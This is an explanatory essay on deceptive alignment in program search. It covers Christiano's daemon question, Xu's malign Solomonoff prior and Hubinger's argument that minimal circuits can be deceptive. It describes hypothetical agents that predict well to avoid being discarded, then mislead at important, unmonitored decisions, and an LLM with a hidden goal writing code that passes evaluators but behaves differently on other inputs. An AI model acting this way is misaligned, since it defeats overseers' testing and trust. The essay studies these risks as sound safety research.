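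Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call it *mesa-optimization* when a learned model is itself an optimizer. In the case they call *deceptive alignment*, the model behaves as its developers want during training because this gets it selected, and may behave differently later.

### Christiano's question

AI researcher Paul Christiano's *Open question* (2018) considers a search for an algorithm that predicted well in the past, which we then use to predict the future. The search might find an agent that has realised only good predictors are kept. The agent would predict well as long as that served its goal, and might later give false predictions that help it at our expense. Christiano calls such an agent a *daemon*.

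Christiano was fairly convinced that Solomonoff induction has this problem, and blamed "too much compute". Solomonoff induction weights programs by length alone, however long they run. Take two made-up programs that fit the same data:

| Program | Length | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct predictor | 140 bits | 2¹⁰ steps |
| Agent | 100 bits | 2⁶⁰ steps |

The direct predictor has to contain facts about the task. The agent's program contains only a simple goal and a general method of reasoning, and the agent works out the rest as it runs, including that it should predict well. The agent's program is 40 bits shorter, so it gets about a trillion times as much weight.

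Every step of reasoning in a circuit uses gates. If part of a circuit works out whether to predict well, and the answer is yes on all the data, we can replace that part with a fixed "yes". The new circuit is smaller and gives the same answers on that data, but it can never decide to stop predicting well. Christiano therefore suspected that the smallest circuit for a task would not be a daemon. This is an intuition rather than a proof, since a daemon's reasoning about its goal may be impossible to separate from its predictions.

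The intuition also covers only one kind of daemon. Wei Dai pointed out in the comments that too little computation can cause trouble too. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but working out from scratch how to do this would take a lot of thought. Wanting tasty food and friends takes less, and people keep wanting these things even where they no longer lead to more descendants. The smallest circuit might use the same kind of shortcut. Christiano agreed, and thought such cases more likely but easier to handle, because testing in a wider range of situations should expose them, whereas an agent that predicts well only to survive has a reason to look for the first chance to cheat unnoticed.

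### How a short program could hide an agent

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu sets out the case against Solomonoff induction in detail. (A *prior* is the weight each hypothesis has before any data comes in.) It goes roughly as follows:

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, takes between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the programming language.
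2. If such a universe runs for long enough, intelligent beings with goals may evolve in it.
3. The beings discover that their universe is simple. They infer that people elsewhere may be running it as one of the programs in Solomonoff induction, and they work out which cells those people would probably read as its output.
4. They simulate other universes, find people who use Solomonoff induction for important decisions, and write correct predictions for them into those cells.
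5. The correct predictions keep the program's weight high. When an important decision comes up, the beings change the prediction to get the outcome they want.

Xu guesses that the rules, the starting pattern and the instruction for reading the output would take 10 to 1,000 bytes in total. This program competes with honest ones, such as a program that simulates our universe and reads off what a particular person types. The honest program needs a lot of bits to pick out one keyboard in a whole universe. The beings have an advantage because they care only about people who use a suitable version of the prior for something important. Xu guesses that this leaves between one in a million and one in a billion universes, and one decision in a thousand, which would save the beings' program 30 to 40 bits.

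Xu argues that a program can predict well at first and later turn deceptive without containing any code for the switch, because the beings it simulates decide to change their predictions as a result of their own reasoning. The program therefore need not be longer than one that just predicts well. Someone who read it would find the rules of the Game of Life, a starting pattern and an instruction to read a certain cell, and could understand every line without discovering the deception. Short code is easy to inspect only if the reader can also work out what happens when it runs.

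Xu also shows how the shortest program can get around a language's restrictions. In a version of Python where every letter outside quotation marks had to appear ten times, a program of 1,000 letters would need 10,000. But Python's `exec` command runs text in quotation marks as ordinary Python, so the shortest version would be `exec`, with each letter repeated ten times, followed by the original program in quotes, for a total of about 1,044 characters. If the new language had safety features that ordinary Python lacks, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass them.

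### Objections to the malign prior

John Wentworth argues in a review of Xu's essay that, with enough data, malign agents have no lasting influence in any computable world, because Solomonoff induction's total loss is guaranteed to stay below a limit. The guarantee fails if the world reacts to the predictions, and Wentworth concludes from this that the danger depends on how people use the predictor.

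Even where the guarantee holds, it leaves some room for sabotage. For our 140-bit direct predictor, it allows about 140 bits of extra loss. Assigning a probability of one in a thousand to something that then happens adds about ten bits of loss, so an agent could make roughly fourteen such errors. Christiano replied to Wentworth that malign agents could save their errors for important decisions on which nobody gets feedback.

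The blogger nostalgebraist asks in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* (2024) how the beings could know what to do. They can influence the Solomonoff prior, but they can't reason about it well, because they live in a computable universe and so can't compute it or simulate anyone who does. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation and reason about that instead. But a practical method has to favour fast programs, and the beings' own universe is a very slow one because it includes so many irrelevant galaxies. It would get little weight, so the beings can't influence the approximation.

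A commenter replied that manipulating a process doesn't require simulating all of it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust without simulating the whole government. The commenter agreed that a prediction method that made the best possible use of its computing power would have no daemons, since no agent inside it could predict better than the alternatives. But the methods people build are not that efficient.

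Cole Wyeth was once sceptical of the argument but now finds no obvious flaw in it. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) lists what the argument requires of the other universe. That universe has to be simple and evolve intelligent life fairly early. Its inhabitants need enormous computing power, must care a great deal about influencing other universes, and may have to coordinate with rivals trying the same thing. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

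In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi argues that the problem doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction, because any very capable predictor might conclude that it is probably in a simulation and predict whatever it expects the simulators to show it. Vanessa Kosoy, another reviewer of Xu's essay, also thinks the attack could threaten neural networks and methods that favour speed, if they can reason well enough. But Matolcsi expects none of this to matter in the real world in the intermediate term, and Christiano also thinks it is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases.

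These are good reasons not to worry about beings in the Game of Life. But in program search, a preference for short code gives no protection against what the code may do over a very long run.

### When the smallest circuit misbehaves

The comments on Christiano's question include a counterexample to the claim that the smallest circuit is always safe, which would strongly support selecting efficient solutions if it were true. Suppose we train a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of poker games. The opponent knows which games are for training and never bluffs in them, so the smallest circuit that predicts those games treats a large bet as a sign of a strong hand. We then lose when the opponent bluffs in a game with higher stakes.

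This example holds regardless of how efficient the search is. It shows that the smallest circuit can copy misleading behaviour from its data, so any theorem that small circuits are safe would have to exclude tasks that already involve a misleading agent. Christiano expected to need such an exclusion. The example doesn't show that selecting for small size creates an agent in tasks that don't already involve one.

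*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) gives an argument that applies to tasks that don't involve an opponent from the start. Suppose a circuit has to handle many tasks like "classify this picture, given these labelled examples". If a direct solution takes 100 gates per task and a general learning procedure takes a million, the learning procedure uses fewer gates once there are more than about 10,000 tasks. The smallest circuit would then search for a policy for the task at hand and run it.

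But the smallest circuit doesn't have to find the smallest policy. Suppose a quick search takes a million gates and finds a policy that takes 120 gates to run, while a thorough search takes 50 million and finds one that takes 100. The quick search gives a much smaller total. It may also favour simple policies, as machine learning tends to. A simple policy may be deceptive, for the reasons Christiano gave.

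The formal part of Hubinger's argument combines all the tasks into one, which picks an original task at random, stays in it, and gives its usual reward. A circuit's expected reward on the combined task is its average over the separate tasks, so the smallest circuit for the separate tasks is also the smallest for the combined task. If that circuit's search returns a deceptive policy for even one of the original tasks, the circuit is deceptive on the combined task whenever that original task comes up.

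The conclusion assumes that, for some natural set of tasks, the smallest circuit works by searching for a policy, and that this search produces a deceptive policy on at least one of those tasks. Hubinger makes a case for both assumptions but proves neither. As a commenter noticed, the proof never uses any property of deception, and would work just as well if "deceptive" were replaced with "polite". It also doesn't require the circuit to search, so the substantive claims about search and deception are all in the assumptions.

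Another commenter doubted the first one. They argued that people use machine learning because they can't write down a direct solution to problems like image recognition, but the smallest possible circuit may be one that nobody could ever find. It might contain good rules for each kind of task instead of a learning procedure. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. Storing solutions for so many functions would take a lot of space, and something like gradient descent is hard to beat. This makes it plausible that the smallest circuit for some tasks runs a search, but it doesn't show that the search would find anything deceptive.

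In 2021 Christiano called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer, but asked whether selecting small circuits was the cause of the problem. In the construction, the outer search finds what it selects for, and the problem comes from an inner search that selects for something else. If the inner search also favoured efficient policies, the counterexample might fail.

### Combining speed with simplicity

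A *speed prior* penalises running time as well as length. In the version Xu describes, the penalty is the logarithm of the running time, so a program of L bits that runs for T steps has a cost of

L + log₂ T.

The agent in our example now totals 100 + 60 = 160 bits and the direct predictor totals 140 + 10 = 150 bits, so the direct predictor gets about a thousand times as much weight.

Filan, Leike and Hutter proved in *Loss bounds and time complexity for speed priors* that a variant of the speed prior can predict any sequence whose probabilities can be estimated reasonably fast. But computing the prior takes doubly exponential time. If that meant 2^(2^n) steps for n bits, the number of steps for ten bits would have 309 digits.

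*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) argues that a training process that favours programs with less computation may select against deceptive ones, because they have to use computation to plan their deception. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* responds with Hubinger's construction, in which both speed and simplicity may favour a model that learns internally if the tasks are varied enough and the model is large enough. What that model learns may be deceptive.

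Favouring speed alone doesn't work either, because the fastest solution may be a table of memorised answers that is useless on new inputs. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger reports on the related problem of getting a model to report what it knows, where none of the extra penalties tried by then worked without a preference for simplicity. According to *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, which summarises Hubinger's later views, deceptive models are simpler and slower than honest ones, but a strong preference for less computation would make models perform too poorly to compete.

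Researchers have also looked for a preference that carries over to any search inside the solution. One proposal is to allow only circuits in which each gate's output goes to a single place, as in Langdon's multiplexer trees. The circuit then can't share one learning procedure among many tasks, so the part for each task should be as small as possible. But this restriction can make the circuit much larger. Each XOR made from AND, OR and NOT uses both of its inputs twice, so the tree needs two copies of everything below each input. For the parity of 1,024 bits, an ordinary circuit needs 4,092 gates, and the same design written as a tree needs about 1.4 million.

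None of these results applies directly to ordinary neural networks, because gradient descent doesn't look for the smallest circuit. The network's layout stays fixed during training, so using fewer neurons isn't rewarded, and the usual penalties favour small weights instead. Gradient descent may not favour inner search either. Looking three moves ahead in a game with 30 options per move requires considering 27,000 sequences, while a learned rule of thumb might need only one calculation. This argument against inner search is weaker for reasoning models, which can spread a search over many passes. It also concerns what training usually produces, whereas Hubinger asked whether penalising computation could rule out deception altogether.

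### Programs, circuits and what the search rewards

Christiano's comparison of the shortest program with the smallest circuit changes both the form of the solution and what the search rewards, but these can be varied separately. A search over programs can penalise running time, and a search over circuits can favour those that a short program could generate, such as a circuit with the same layer repeated a million times. Such a circuit search would favour simplicity much as Solomonoff induction does. Christiano's example of a strong preference for simplicity in practice is weight sharing in neural networks, which are circuits. So the danger in the malign prior argument comes from rewarding short descriptions while ignoring running time, not from using a symbolic language.

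Real program searches usually take running time into account. AlphaEvolve's evolved search procedures had perhaps 100 seconds each, far too little to simulate a universe until life evolves. In the comments on Wyeth's essay, one participant argues that Solomonoff induction still works sensibly when restricted to programs below a certain length and running time, and that similar bounds on its errors hold. Another replies that the best program within those limits might be a smaller prediction method with its own goals, which could keep its average error low and choose carefully when to be wrong. A time limit therefore rules out programs that simulate whole universes, but it doesn't rule out every agent.

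Restricting the language can exclude more deceptive solutions. The scoring rule in Google's data centres, for example, has no memory or loops, so it cannot store a plan. This protection depends on the language having no equivalent of `exec`. A search over unrestricted Python programs that run to thousands of lines and perhaps call a language model has no such protection.

Real searches also don't find the shortest program or the smallest circuit. Evolutionary search keeps whatever scores well, and Langdon's trees were more than 99% neutral code. So Christiano's reason for trusting the smallest circuit, that it has no room for unnecessary reasoning, doesn't apply to the programs these searches find either.

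In LLM-driven evolution, the more realistic concern is that the language model writing the candidates might have a hidden goal. It could then write code that behaves well on the evaluator's inputs and differently on others, even when the finished program is too simple to have goals. The problem would come from training the language model by gradient descent, and searching over programs would carry it into the code. Exhaustive tests and proofs work as well against such code as against accidental faults. When an evaluator checks only examples, someone also has to read the code for conditions that the examples never trigger.
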